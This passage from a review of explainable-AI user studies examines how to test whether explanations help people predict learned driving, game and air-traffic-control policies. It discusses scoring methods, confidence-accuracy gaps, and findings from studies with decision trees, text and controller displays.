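The person who always answers "no change" has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct "no change" answers). With 10 switches and 10 non-switches, the corrected rates are equal, which gives the correct d′ of 0. With 5 switches and 95 non-switches, however, the same correction gives a d′ of about 1.2 to someone who noticed nothing. Using equal numbers of switches and non-switches avoids this problem.

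Twenty pairs give only a rough score for one person. For the participant with a d′ of 1.37, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.6, so a study has to average over many people. If people's true sensitivities vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the study would need about 40 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 in average d′.

### Timing and confidence

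The error in a predicted switch time is the predicted time minus the actual time. Averaging these errors can make a wrong belief look accurate. Someone who believes in the fixed 30 m limit expects the switch one second too early at a closing speed of 3.75 m/s and one second too late at 7.5 m/s, so the errors average to zero. Studies should therefore report the average size of the error, ignoring sign, and how often predictions are late, because a late prediction leaves an operator less time to respond.

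The switch times also need to vary widely. If they all lie between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, a person who always answers "2 seconds" is never off by more than half a second. Timing error can be measured only for the switches that people report, so someone who reports just the obvious ones may look very precise. Reporting d′ alongside the timing error lets readers see this.

Confidence matters because operators are less likely to check a prediction they feel sure of. In Cohen and colleagues' study, people who saw no signal rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 7, although only about 14% of their answers were right. With the robot's body movements, accuracy rose to 44% but confidence fell to 4.2. Anyone who measured only confidence would have concluded that the movements made the robot harder to predict.

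Some researchers, including Tambwekar and Gombolay, combine confidence and correctness in one score. DeGuzman and Donmez gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", then multiplied by confidence on a scale from 1 to 7. This penalises confident mistakes but can rank a less accurate person higher. A person with ten right answers at a confidence of 3 gets 30 points, while one with eight right and two wrong, all at 7, gets 42. Reporting average confidence separately for right and wrong answers is clearer. Confidence ratings can also improve the measure of sensitivity. Stanislaw and Todorov show how each level of confidence provides another pair of hit and false-alarm rates, which can be used to check the assumptions behind d′.

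### People predict manoeuvres more than exact paths

According to *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers usually measure a robot's predictability by how far its path differs from the one people expected, or by a similar forecast error. These measures suit people who picture an exact path, but there is some evidence that people think in broader patterns.

In *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) asked 22 people to predict the next three movements of a simulated car on a highway, and of a robot heading for one of several goals among obstacles. In each trial, participants watched four complete interactions and part of a fifth, then made predictions from five starting positions. The researchers compared these predictions with those of two computer models, one that sorted behaviour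 into a small number of patterns, such as merging left or staying in lane, and one that represented it on a continuous scale. The model with distinct patterns matched people's predictions significantly better in both settings.

The evidence is limited. Participants came from two university communities, and the score compared only the directions of the predicted movements, so it couldn't show how well people anticipate speed. It also measured how closely the models matched people, not whether people predicted the robot's movements correctly. The researchers then tested the models on a large set of recorded traffic, but that test compared the models' predictions with how the cars moved, so it gave no further evidence about how people predict.

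Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, cite research suggesting that people often see others as following a script, such as waiting for a green light and then going. In their study, 25 people watched 20 steps of a person's moves on a grid and predicted the next five. People were much better than the researchers' prediction program at anticipating a clockwise patrol or someone moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The program did better on the rule "move up if possible, otherwise down". Evidently, even a short rule can be hard for people to pick up by watching.

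If people do predict in patterns, a score based on exact paths can rank them incorrectly. Suppose a car starts braking at 2 m/s², and the test compares predicted and actual positions two seconds later. The car is then 4 m behind where it would have been at constant speed, so a participant who expected no braking is off by 4 m. Another who expected braking at the right moment, but at 5 m/s², is off by 6 m. The score ranks the first participant higher, although only the second anticipated the braking.

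A better approach is to score the manoeuvre (keep, brake or change lane) first and its timing separately. The researcher should fix the categories before the test, and they must be narrow enough for the operator's purpose. If "brake" and "change lane" both counted as "reacts", the fifth pair in the table would no longer contain a switch.

### Asking people whether they understand

A simpler approach is to ask people how predictable the policy seems. *CausalXRL* (2026), for instance, measures predictability by how strongly participants agree with the statement "I feel I can anticipate the agents' next moves". Someone who is confident but wrong could agree as strongly as someone who always predicts the moves correctly.

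Gyevnar and Towers argue that studies should measure what people can do with an explanation. They think ratings measure opinions about the explanation and may depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. Objective measures have weaknesses too. The next action may be easy to guess, and predicting it explains little about behaviour over hundreds of steps. Response times are easy to record but very noisy. Gyevnar and Towers would keep ratings as a supplement, partly because a gap between confidence and accuracy can show that an explanation misleads people.

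Their paper contains no experiment, but Towers and other colleagues tested one of its proposals in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as soon as possible. Each of 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation, answered four questions about each, and chose the agent's goal from the four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

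| Explanation | Goal identified | Average rated understanding (1 to 5) | Confident answers | Confident answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 | 68% | 57% |
| Text and chart of expected rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 | 45% | 37% |
| Sentence giving the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 55% | 28% |
| Image highlighting what influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 | 47% | 24% |

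Participants rated their understanding of the one-sentence explanation almost as highly as that of the video, but their predictions with the explanation were about as accurate as guessing. They rated their understanding of the reward chart lowest, yet their predictions with it were the second most accurate.

Some of the scores also illustrate the problems described above. The reward chart did well mainly on the agent that tried to lose a life (50.5%). This was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants could identify it by the minus sign. With the one-sentence explanation, participants recognised the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but much of that apparent success came from a preference for answering "survive", which they also chose for about a third of the other agents.

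The study covered one game and had no group without an explanation, and each person answered only four questions per explanation. Some participants reported that the task or the explanations were confusing. A person who identifies a goal may also still not know when the next action will change. Even so, the study is good evidence against using ratings in place of a test.

### A checklist for published claims

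Before accepting that an explanation makes a policy predictable, a reader can check the following:

- Did participants predict what the policy would do, or only rate how well they understood it?
- Were they the kind of people who will use the explanation?
- Did they work from memory, or could they read the answer off the explanation?
- Were the test scenes new, and did enough of them lie close to a decision boundary?
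- Would common sense, or a simple wrong rule, have given the same answers?
- Did a randomly chosen group see the same clips without the explanation?
- Does the study report false alarms as well as correctly predicted switches?
- Did participants have to predict when the action would change, with no more time than an operator would have?
- Were people more confident when they were right than when they were wrong?

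## Prediction tests with trees, text and programs

A tree diagram, a paragraph and a few lines of code can all state the same rule, but people may predict what a policy will do better from one than from another. Tambwekar and Gombolay tested this with 231 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

### One highway policy in four formats

The policy drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway. It was a decision tree that asked three yes-or-no questions before each action and had eight leaves. Tambwekar and Gombolay picked it from a collection of 200 policies that people had specified for the car. Each participant saw it in only one format:

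- a tree diagram
- template text, a paragraph that a program generated from the tree
- simplified text, which gave the same rules in plainer words with indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

The tree was the policy itself, and the other formats restated it exactly, so differences in people's predictions can't come from errors in copying the policy.

Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car, which they could replay throughout the study. The same policy drove the car in both versions of the video, but the car reached a finish line in one and crashed in the other. Participants then watched four 8-second clips. After each clip, they predicted the car's next few actions by choosing from five options, such as moving right and speeding up, and rated their confidence. They then answered the same four questions again with the explanation available, and finished with a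 survey about usability and trust.

### A score for confidence and correctness

For each question i, δᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The confidence cᵢ runs from 0.2 ("not confident at all") to 1 ("extremely confident"). The score is

score = (sum of cᵢδᵢ with the explanation) − (sum of cᵢδᵢ without it),

where each sum covers the four questions. It can range from −8 to 8. An invented participant might answer like this:

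| Question | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, 0.6 | right, 0.8 |
| 2 | wrong, 0.8 | right, 0.6 |
| 3 | right, 0.4 | right, 0.8 |
| 4 | wrong, 0.6 | wrong, 0.4 |
| Sum | −0.4 | 1.8 |

The score is 1.8 − (−0.4) = 2.2, although the participant got only one more question right.

A person can score high without getting any more answers right. Someone who gets all four questions wrong both times, first with full confidence (−4) and then with the lowest confidence (−0.8), scores 3.2. An operator who loses confidence in a wrong belief may be safer, but still can't anticipate the policy. The number of right answers, which Tambwekar and Gombolay also report, is a better measure of whether people can anticipate the policy.

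### The most accurate format and the best liked

People with the tree got about 1.26 more of the four questions right than people with simplified text (95% confidence interval about 0.5 to 2.0), and about 1.14 more than people with template text (about 0.4 to 1.8). These estimates adjust for how many questions each person got right beforehand. The tree's advantage is clear, but its size is uncertain because the intervals are wide.

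The weighted score was 2.5 points higher in the tree group and 1.4 points higher in the program group than in the simplified-text group. Tambwekar and Gombolay report no matching advantage for the program group in the number of correct answers, so part of its lead may come from changes in confidence.

One possible reason for the tree's success is that text has to repeat conditions. A full description of the driving policy in the earlier examples would state the condition on the gap ahead twice, once for changing lane and once for braking. For a tree with eight leaves and three conditions for each, a complete list contains 24 conditions. Someone with the diagram answers three questions and can ignore the other branches. One participant complained that the simplified text used separate statements for left and right where one would have been enough.

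Participants rated simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. They rated the program as the hardest format to use, even though it led to higher weighted scores than simplified text. One participant called the program "functionally useless", and another said it made them doubt their first choice.

Tambwekar and Gombolay report that simplified text beat the tree on only one of the survey's five scales, usefulness. The other scales were ease of use, attitude, intention to use, and trust. The tree and both kinds of text beat the program on ease of use, and no format significantly affected trust. The survey also asked about the "explainable agent" as a whole, using statements such as "Using this explainable agent would be useful for me". People could have agreed because they liked the idea of a car that explains itself in plain words, whether or not the words had helped them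 predict anything.

In *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions! An Evaluation Of AI Agent Transparency*, Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026) compared descriptive, generative and causal explanations of agents trained by reinforcement learning. How useful people found these explanations depended on whether the aim was to predict an agent's behaviour or to understand it. An engineer who asks only whether an explanation is useful may therefore learn whether it helps people understand the agent, when the operator needs to predict what it will do. In a separate technical check, the researchers found problems with how faithfully the causal explanations represented the agents.

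### Computing experience and the crash video

In Tambwekar and Gombolay's study, the less computing experience people had, the better simplified text did relative to the tree and the program on the weighted score. People with more experience also favored text over the program by less when rating usefulness. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience, and they rated it themselves, so the study gives at best a rough idea of the effect. Whether people thought they learned better from pictures or from words made no significant difference to their scores or ratings.

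Seeing the crash worsened people's attitude towards the system, measured on a scale that covered how pleasant and how wise it would be to use. Seeing the crash had no significant effect on their weighted scores or on their ratings of usefulness, ease of use and intention to use. It may have affected trust, but the data didn't meet the assumptions of the statistical test. People's attitudes towards a system could therefore worsen after an accident even if they could still predict what it would do just as well.

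### Limits of the highway study

A person had specified the policy, and it fitted exactly into a tree with eight leaves. A tree for a learned network may have to be far larger, or may be wrong in some states. People also tend to write rules about things they can see, such as the car ahead, while a network can combine its inputs in ways that have no everyday description. With a longer policy, the tree's advantage over text might grow, because the text would have to repeat more conditions, or might disappear once the diagram no longer fits on a screen.

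Participants also answered the same four questions twice, and everyone had an explanation the second time. Practice alone could therefore explain any improvement between the two attempts. This matters little for the comparison between formats, since every group repeated the questions. The study shows that the tree worked better than text, but not whether the text helped at all.

Participants could consult the explanation during the second round, and Tambwekar and Gombolay do not describe a realistic time limit, so the results apply better to an engineer at a desk than to a driver. Tambwekar and Gombolay chose the four clips to cover different kinds of behaviour, such as keeping speed or overtaking on the left, and did not vary the distance to a decision boundary. They also suggest a study over several days, because people might prefer a different format after practice.

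### Working out a learned policy's action by hand

In some experiments with learned policies, people are given a list of inputs and asked to calculate the action. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silva, Killian and colleagues gave 15 people policies for balancing a pole on a cart. Each person worked out the action in five states with each of three formats: a decision tree, a rule list (a chain of if-then rules that the reader tries in order) and a small neural network. Silva and colleagues had trained the tree and the list in softened form and then hardened them.

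People finished significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both higher for interpretability and usability. Silva and colleagues had simplified the network by reducing its weights to two values, to make the calculation less frustrating. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up. The paper reports times and ratings but not how many answers were right, so the faster answers may not have been more accurate.

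Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, counted how many of a policy's outputs people calculated correctly. They trained continuous control trees to set a simulated car's acceleration and steering or lane changes. The 34 participants worked with a tree, a paragraph version of a tree, and a neural network. For each format, participants calculated two outputs from each of three sets of inputs, giving six answers per format.

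Participants were more accurate with the tree than with the network. They were also much faster with either the tree or the paragraph than with the network, and they rated both higher. The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or ratings, which at first seems to conflict with the highway study.

The two tasks differed, though. Paleja and colleagues gave people the inputs as numbers, so they only had to follow the rule. Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants had to judge the traffic from a clip and then predict several actions in a row. Making the relevant condition easy to find may help more when people also have to work out the state. With 34 participants, Paleja and colleagues could also have missed a moderate difference between the tree and the paragraph.

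Participants did not improve with practice. They were most accurate and fastest on their first set of inputs, perhaps because they grew tired or because the later scenes contained more cars. Some also saw a picture of the traffic, but it did not help significantly, and average accuracy was slightly lower with it. Participants may have been doing arithmetic without imagining the scene, whereas an operator has to start from the scene.

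The same paper shows that a learned driving policy can be small enough to print. In a simulation of a stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan, the policy took 19 numbers as input, including the distances and speeds of the vehicles ahead and behind in each of four lanes. A tree with four leaves and 49 parameters achieved a return of 911, compared with 901 for a network with 862 parameters. In ten test runs, neither caused a collision or an unsafe lane change. A test like Tambwekar and Gombolay's could therefore use a learned policy without showing people an enormous tree.

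### A test of the copy instead of the policy

Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to trace a decision tree that copies a network playing Ms. Pac-Man. Each person answered four questions with the tree in view, then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's action, so someone could answer every question correctly and still mispredict the network wherever the tree's action differs from the network's.

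The results appear in an appendix as charts of answers, response times and trust ratings, and the text gives no overall accuracy. The questions are also hard to match to the tree. The paper's worked example tests feature 13 first, then features 7 and 11. The four questions list values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so a reader would have to assume a value for feature 13 to start at the top of the tree. Many of the listed values are in the thousands, while the feature values in the worked examples are all below 13. The questions may have come from a different version of the tree.

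The study tested no other explanation format and had no group without an explanation, so even a clear accuracy figure would not support the paper's broader conclusion that the method preserves human comprehensibility and trust.

### Text from a language model

Zhang and colleagues tested their language-model explanations of tree branches on 29 university students. The task was a simulated search and rescue mission on a grid, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed hand-written policies. One policy explored every room before clearing any rubble, and another cleared rubble as soon as it came into view.

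Participants watched an agent, predicted its next action, read an explanation, marked anything that seemed false, and predicted again. The explanations came from four sources:

- a language model that received the relevant branch of the tree
- a language model that received examples of the agent's past states and actions
- a fixed template that spelled out the branch
- a human expert

With the language model's text about the branch, the odds of a right prediction (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about 4 times as high as with no explanation. They were 14 times as high as with text based on past examples and 18 times as high as with the template. The expert's explanations led to about the same accuracy as the branch-based text.

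If people were right half the time without an explanation, the ratios would imply 80% accuracy with the branch-based text, 22% with the example-based text and 18% with the template. This calculation assumes that all three ratios come from one statistical model, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a direct comparison between either of the last two formats and no explanation. Still, the figures suggest that a poor explanation can make people's predictions less accurate than no explanation would.

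The template contained the same conditions as the language model received, so listing the rules evidently wasn't enough. The language model also inferred the agent's goal. For example, if an agent's branch tests only for unexplored rooms, the model can infer that the agent is exploring and will ignore the rubble for now. Someone who knows the goal can often tell where the agent will go next without checking the conditions.

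The branch may stop helping just when the action is about to change. In a separate test, the language model GPT-4 predicted the agents' next actions from its own explanations. For the policy that cleared rubble at once, GPT-4's predictions from explanations written with the branch were right in 80% of cases when the agent was still some distance from its goal. When the agent was going to reach its goal on the current move, accuracy fell to 40%, compared with 65% for explanations written without the branch. Zhang and colleagues point out that a branch contains only the rules behind the current action, which often don't determine the next one. The drop was smaller for the policy that explored first, from 95% to 80%, and each figure is based on only 20 cases.

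Participants' preferences again did not match their accuracy. They liked the branch-based text no more than the example-based text, even though they predicted far better with it. They preferred the expert's text, which gave them no significant advantage. In interviews, some said they had noticed that the example-based explanations did not fit the agent's strategy, but had accepted them because they could have been true under a different policy. Participants also could not reliably spot errors, as there was no significant relationship between the statements they marked as false and those that were false.

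Explanations that separate what is certain from what is only possible may help people make better predictions. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* compared a newer method of explaining the policies of teams of agents with an older one, and each participant used both. People answered more prediction questions correctly with the newer method, which made this separation. The paper attributes the improvement to the separation, but the newer method also described how the agents' tasks depended on one another, which the older one didn't. Since the study compared only these two methods, it doesn't show how people would have done with no explanation.

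### Predicting a teammate

An operator often has to predict what a policy will do while doing other work. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) studied this in Minecraft, where a software agent gathered materials while a person built a house. The agent followed decision trees with four leaves each, which the researchers designed by hand and adjusted after a pilot study to make the agent cooperative.

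In Paleja and colleagues' first experiment, 48 people watched three episodes of about 10 minutes each. One episode came with no explanation, one with a short status phrase about the agent's current decision, and one with the agent's decision tree, with the active branch highlighted. The researchers interrupted each episode every two minutes to ask questions. The standard procedure they adapted blanks the display during questions, so people have to answer from memory.

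The prediction questions asked what the agent would do next, what it would do if its inputs were different, and which inputs would lead to a more helpful action. The last two test whether people know what makes the action change, much as the paired scenes for the driving policy do. People answered the prediction questions significantly better with the tree than with no explanation. The status phrase helped them understand the agent's current decision, but Paleja and colleagues report that it did not significantly improve their predictions. This makes sense because the phrase gave the outcome of one decision, while the tree also showed the conditions for the other decisions.

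In the second experiment, thirty players, each with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, built the house with the agent's help. Paleja and colleagues divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how quickly they had built the house alone. Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with the tree or no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations, and slower still when the display also showed the agent's guess about what they were doing.

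The tree therefore improved people's predictions when they only had to watch, but did not speed up their work. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already expected a cooperative agent to behave as it did, so the explanation took attention without adding much. Participants as a whole still rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent with no explanation. The researchers split participants into novices and experts only after collecting the data, which makes the difference between the groups more tentative.

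*Mental models of mere mortals with explanations of reinforcement learning* (Anderson and colleagues, 2020) is an earlier study that also used a game, but its participants only watched. According to Paleja and colleagues, an AI system played a simple strategy game and participants received different kinds of explanation. Tambwekar and Gombolay report that the study assessed how accurate people's mental models were and what information they used to make predictions. These measures help explain why someone predicts badly, but an observer has far more attention to spare for an explanation than someone who is also playing.

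Even a study with a comparison group can be hard to interpret if the groups differ in more than the explanation. The prediction test in *CausalXRL* used a strategy game in which players build workers and soldiers. In one question, participants chose from six possible plans to predict how the agent would respond if its opponent built heavy units. Participants with no explanation could look back at earlier states of the game, but those with causal diagrams could not. If the diagram group did worse, the missing history might be the cause, and if it did better, the diagrams would have had to make up for the missing history.

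Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested a learned policy in live play, using their version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. One part of the policy chooses among twelve subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another carries out the movements. The program announced the chosen subtask in text or speech. Constant announcements had overwhelmed people in a pilot, so the program made them only at certain moments, such as when the player was in the way, and at least six seconds apart.

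The 38 participants averaged 125 points without announcements and 114 with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4, so a substantial loss or a small benefit remains possible. Scores rose fastest over the four sessions for people who heard the announcements, but this difference wasn't significant either. Several people given text said they had not noticed it until later sessions.

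The study measured game scores, not people's predictions. A player might know exactly where the agent was going and still be too busy to use that knowledge. The announcements could also be wrong as predictions, because the policy sometimes switched to another subtask before finishing the announced one. Players couldn't tell from a message about the current choice what would cause such a switch.

### What the designs have in common

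| Study | Was the policy learned? | Was the explanation in view? | Did the test target decision boundaries? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tambwekar and Gombolay | No, a person specified it | Yes | No | Tree users got 1.14 to 1.26 more of four questions right than text users |
| Silva and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Trees and rule lists were faster to use than a simplified network; no accuracy reported |
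| Paleja and colleagues, driving | Yes | Yes | No | Trees gave more right answers than a network; no significant difference between tree and paragraph |
| Qian and colleagues | Yes, but scoring used a copy | Yes | No | Charts of answers, with no overall accuracy in the text |
| Zhang and colleagues | No, hand-written | Shown just before the second prediction | Not in the test with people | Odds of a right answer about 4 times as high as with no explanation |
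| Paleja and colleagues, Minecraft viewers | No, hand-designed | Yes while watching, but the procedure blanks the display for questions | Partly, through questions about changed inputs | Trees improved prediction over no explanation |
| Fernandes and Sardinha | Yes | Briefly, during play | No prediction questions | No significant difference in game scores |

Only two studies in the table found that people predicted better with an explanation than without one, and both used hand-made policies. The studies of learned policies compared readable formats with a network, tested a single format, or measured something other than prediction. They show that people can calculate a learned policy's action from a small tree, but not that the tree would help someone who has already watched the policy for a while.

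None of the studies asked people when the policy would switch. They also didn't choose scenes by their distance from a decision boundary, so a participant with a belief like the fixed 30 m limit could have done well on many of the questions. The Minecraft questions about changed inputs come closest to testing for such beliefs, but the agent's trees had only four leaves and its behaviour was meant to be helpful.

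Fairly modest changes to Tambwekar and Gombolay's experiment would fill these gaps. The car could run a learned tree like the one for Interstate 94, and the clips could come in pairs that differ in one vehicle. Researchers would remove the explanation before the test. A fifth group would watch the same clips without any explanation. The original study had about 58 people per format, so the new group would bring the total to about 290. If scores varied as much as in the original, this study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one question in four between any two groups.

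## What air traffic controllers did with explanations

Most of the people in those experiments had never worked with an automated system. In three European research projects, air traffic controllers in simulators received automated advice with varying amounts of explanation.

### The controller's task and the solution-space diagram

Controllers give pilots mandatory instructions to turn, climb or descend. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic standard taught to UK trainees, which is to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Trainees also learn to leave traffic on paths that would stay safe if they gave no further instructions. Controllers' current tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts, but do not suggest what to do. Controllers are therefore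 used to finding their own solutions, and they compare any automated advice with them.

A solution-space diagram shows which speeds and headings would bring one aircraft too close to another. Suppose aircraft A flies north at 400 knots. Aircraft B is at the same altitude, 30 nautical miles north and 30 nautical miles east of A, and flies west at 400 knots. They will reach the same point in 4.5 minutes.

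They are now 42.4 nautical miles apart. They will pass less than 5 nautical miles apart if A's velocity relative to B points within arcsin(5/42.4), or about 6.8°, of the line from A to B. At equal speeds, turning A by some angle rotates this relative velocity by half as much, so any heading within about 13.5° of north leads to a conflict. Repeating the calculation for other speeds gives a zone of unsafe combinations of heading and speed, shown in red on the diagram. Green rings mark speeds.

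The diagram shows which manoeuvres are safe, whereas the ACAS Xu maps show the policy's decision boundary. A must turn by 2 × arcsin(m/42.4) to pass at a distance of m nautical miles. A policy that aims for 6.6 nautical miles would turn A by 18°, and one that aims for 10.7 would turn it by 29°. The red zone is the same for both policies because it depends only on the traffic and the separation standard. A controller can therefore use the diagram to check that an advised turn is safe, but not to predict which turn the policy will advise or when.

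### Three kinds of advice on three displays

The EU-funded MAHALO project tested this diagram with working controllers. Westin, Borst and colleagues ran simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). They excluded two controllers because of errors in their data and analysed the other 32 (18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden). *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) gives the total as 35.

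Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same people supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and advised a new heading whenever two aircraft were in conflict. The advisories came from three sources:

- Personal advisories followed the controller's own habits in the first session.
- Group advisories came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions.
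- Optimised advisories ignored controllers' habits. Reinforcement learning adjusted the settings of a conventional avoidance algorithm, mainly how far apart the aircraft should pass and how early to act.

Westin and colleagues had planned to train a network for each controller but had too little data, so they built the personal advisories from patterns they found in each controller's solutions. Only the optimised advisories involved reinforcement learning.

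There were also three displays. The simplest showed the advised heading as a line (a vector). The second added the solution-space diagram, and the third added both the diagram and a text explanation that included the advisory's target distance. Each controller saw all nine combinations of source and display in two traffic scenarios, for a total of 18 runs.

Controllers could accept an advisory or change it, for example by adjusting the heading a few degrees, and those in Sweden could also reject it. The simulator then paused while they rated how much they agreed with the advisory, how closely it matched their own solution, and whether they understood why the system had suggested it. They rated their workload at the end of each run. The researchers recorded how long controllers took to respond and how much they changed the planned separation.

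### Which advice controllers preferred

The display had no significant main effect. If anything, the data leaned towards less favourable responses as the display showed more.

This is weaker evidence about understanding than about agreement. For ratings of understanding, the statistical test compared all nine combinations at once, so it could not isolate the effect of the display. The ratings also had little room to rise. In Sweden, the middle half of the ratings for personal advisories already lay between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale when controllers saw only the vector.

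The source of the advice did affect how controllers responded, but not consistently. Controllers agreed most with the optimised advisories in one Italian scenario and least in one Swedish scenario. In the Italian scenario, they changed the planned separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles for the optimised advisories, compared with 1.62 for the personal ones.

Westin and colleagues suggest this was partly because the optimised advisories differed between the countries. In Italy, the advisories aimed for 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles, depending on the scenario, and appeared about 20 seconds into the run. In Sweden, they aimed for about 10.5 nautical miles and appeared after 96 to 114 seconds.

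The personal advisories also imitated some controllers poorly. In the Italian scenario above, controllers who saw only the vector rated the personal advisories as less like their own solutions than the optimised ones were. Each personal advisory was based on only six solutions to the same conflict, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction, or how far apart the aircraft passed.

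### When an explanation makes advice less welcome

Westin and colleagues then split the controllers by their preferred separation. In the first session, half had kept aircraft about as far apart as the optimised advisory did, while the other half's preferred separation differed more from the advisory's.

For controllers whose preferences were close to the optimised advisories, responses stayed the same or improved as the display showed more. The others tended to give lower ratings and make larger changes, though one of the Swedish scenarios was an exception. In one Italian scenario with the diagram and text, the median change was zero in the first group and 2.57 nautical miles among the others.

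The finding is plausible but tentative. The groups had only seven or nine people each, and the researchers formed them after noticing a pattern in the data. Seven measures, two scenarios in each of two countries, and three displays make 84 possible comparisons. About four would be significant by chance, and Westin and colleagues report eleven significant ones. In one, the controllers whose preferences were further away agreed more with the advice when they saw only the vector.

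The pattern probably arose because the text stated the separation the advisory aimed for. A controller who prefers a separation of 7 nautical miles may accept an advisory drawn as a line on the screen, but change it after reading that it aims for 10.5. Westin and colleagues conclude that better understanding does not necessarily increase agreement or acceptance. They think an explanation should help controllers decide whether the advice suits the situation. The project's official summary, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, adds that a good explanation of poor advice should make controllers less willing to accept it.

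The target separation could also have helped controllers anticipate later advisories. In the example with aircraft A and B, a controller who knows that the system aims for 10.7 nautical miles can work out that it will turn A by about 29° if it turns A. The controller would still need to know which aircraft it will turn, in which direction and when. Westin and colleagues asked controllers only whether they understood an advisory that was already on the screen, and did not ask them to predict any of this.

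### A plain solution, a heat map and a storyboard

The ARTIMATION project gave controllers more elaborate explanations. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested these explanations on 21 people at a training school in Toulouse. There were 11 experts and 10 students, according to the paper's methods section and to *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026), which describes the same participants. The first paper's abstract reverses the two numbers. Most of the experts were instructors.

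The advice came from a genetic algorithm, not a learned policy. For each conflict, the program generates many sets of flight paths and scores them by how long any conflicts last, how long the paths are and how many turns they need. It keeps mostly the best sets, combines and randomly alters them, and repeats the process. Because of the random changes, it may give different advice for the same conflict, which would make the advice harder to anticipate.

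Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the proposed solution for 30 to 60 seconds, drew their own solution and answered questions. They saw three displays:

- The plain display showed the proposed paths, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added green areas where the algorithm had found safe paths and red areas where it had found conflicts.
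- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the last moment at which a turn would still work.

The heat map, like the solution-space diagram, shows which paths are safe but not which one the algorithm would choose. The storyboard's last possible turn is a deadline for the controller and does not predict when the system will act.

Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the averages.

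| Statement | Plain | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is clear and understandable | 3.67 | 3.22 | 2.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the system proposed it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the system proposed it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident when using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |

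The added material made the tool seem less clear, and participants did not feel that they understood the reasons for a solution any better. The average was the same for all three displays in hard conflicts, where an explanation might seem most useful.

These averages probably don't cover all 21 people. An average of 21 whole-number ratings can be 3.19 or 3.24, but not 3.22. Every figure in the table is a multiple of one ninth, as it would be if nine or eighteen people had answered.

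In interviews, all 11 controllers in the expert group preferred the plain display, as did 6 of the 10 students. Controllers said the plain display was quicker to read and the heat map could hide information on the radar screen. They also worried that the storyboard could distract them while other traffic moved. Many preferred to call up the tool only when needed. The experts usually judged a proposal against their own solution. Students were more open to proposals they had not thought of, and some began to doubt their own solutions.

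Using brain recordings from these participants, Cartocci and colleagues report a lower workload with the heat map than with the plain display, and a greater willingness to use the system. Hurter and colleagues had found less willingness with the heat map, with an average of 2.23 compared with 3.22 for the plain display. Participants may have found the heat map less tiring to look at and still not have wanted it on their radar screens, which would reconcile the lower workload with Hurter and colleagues' finding but wouldn't explain the conflicting results on willingness.

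Neither paper settles whether the displays help people anticipate the system. Hurter and colleagues distinguish between describing a system, enabling people to predict its output, and enabling them to correct it. They write that they could so far attempt only the description.

### When controllers want an explanation

The TAPAS project studied when controllers want an explanation. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues tested two reinforcement-learning systems with staff from ENAIRE, Spain's air navigation provider.

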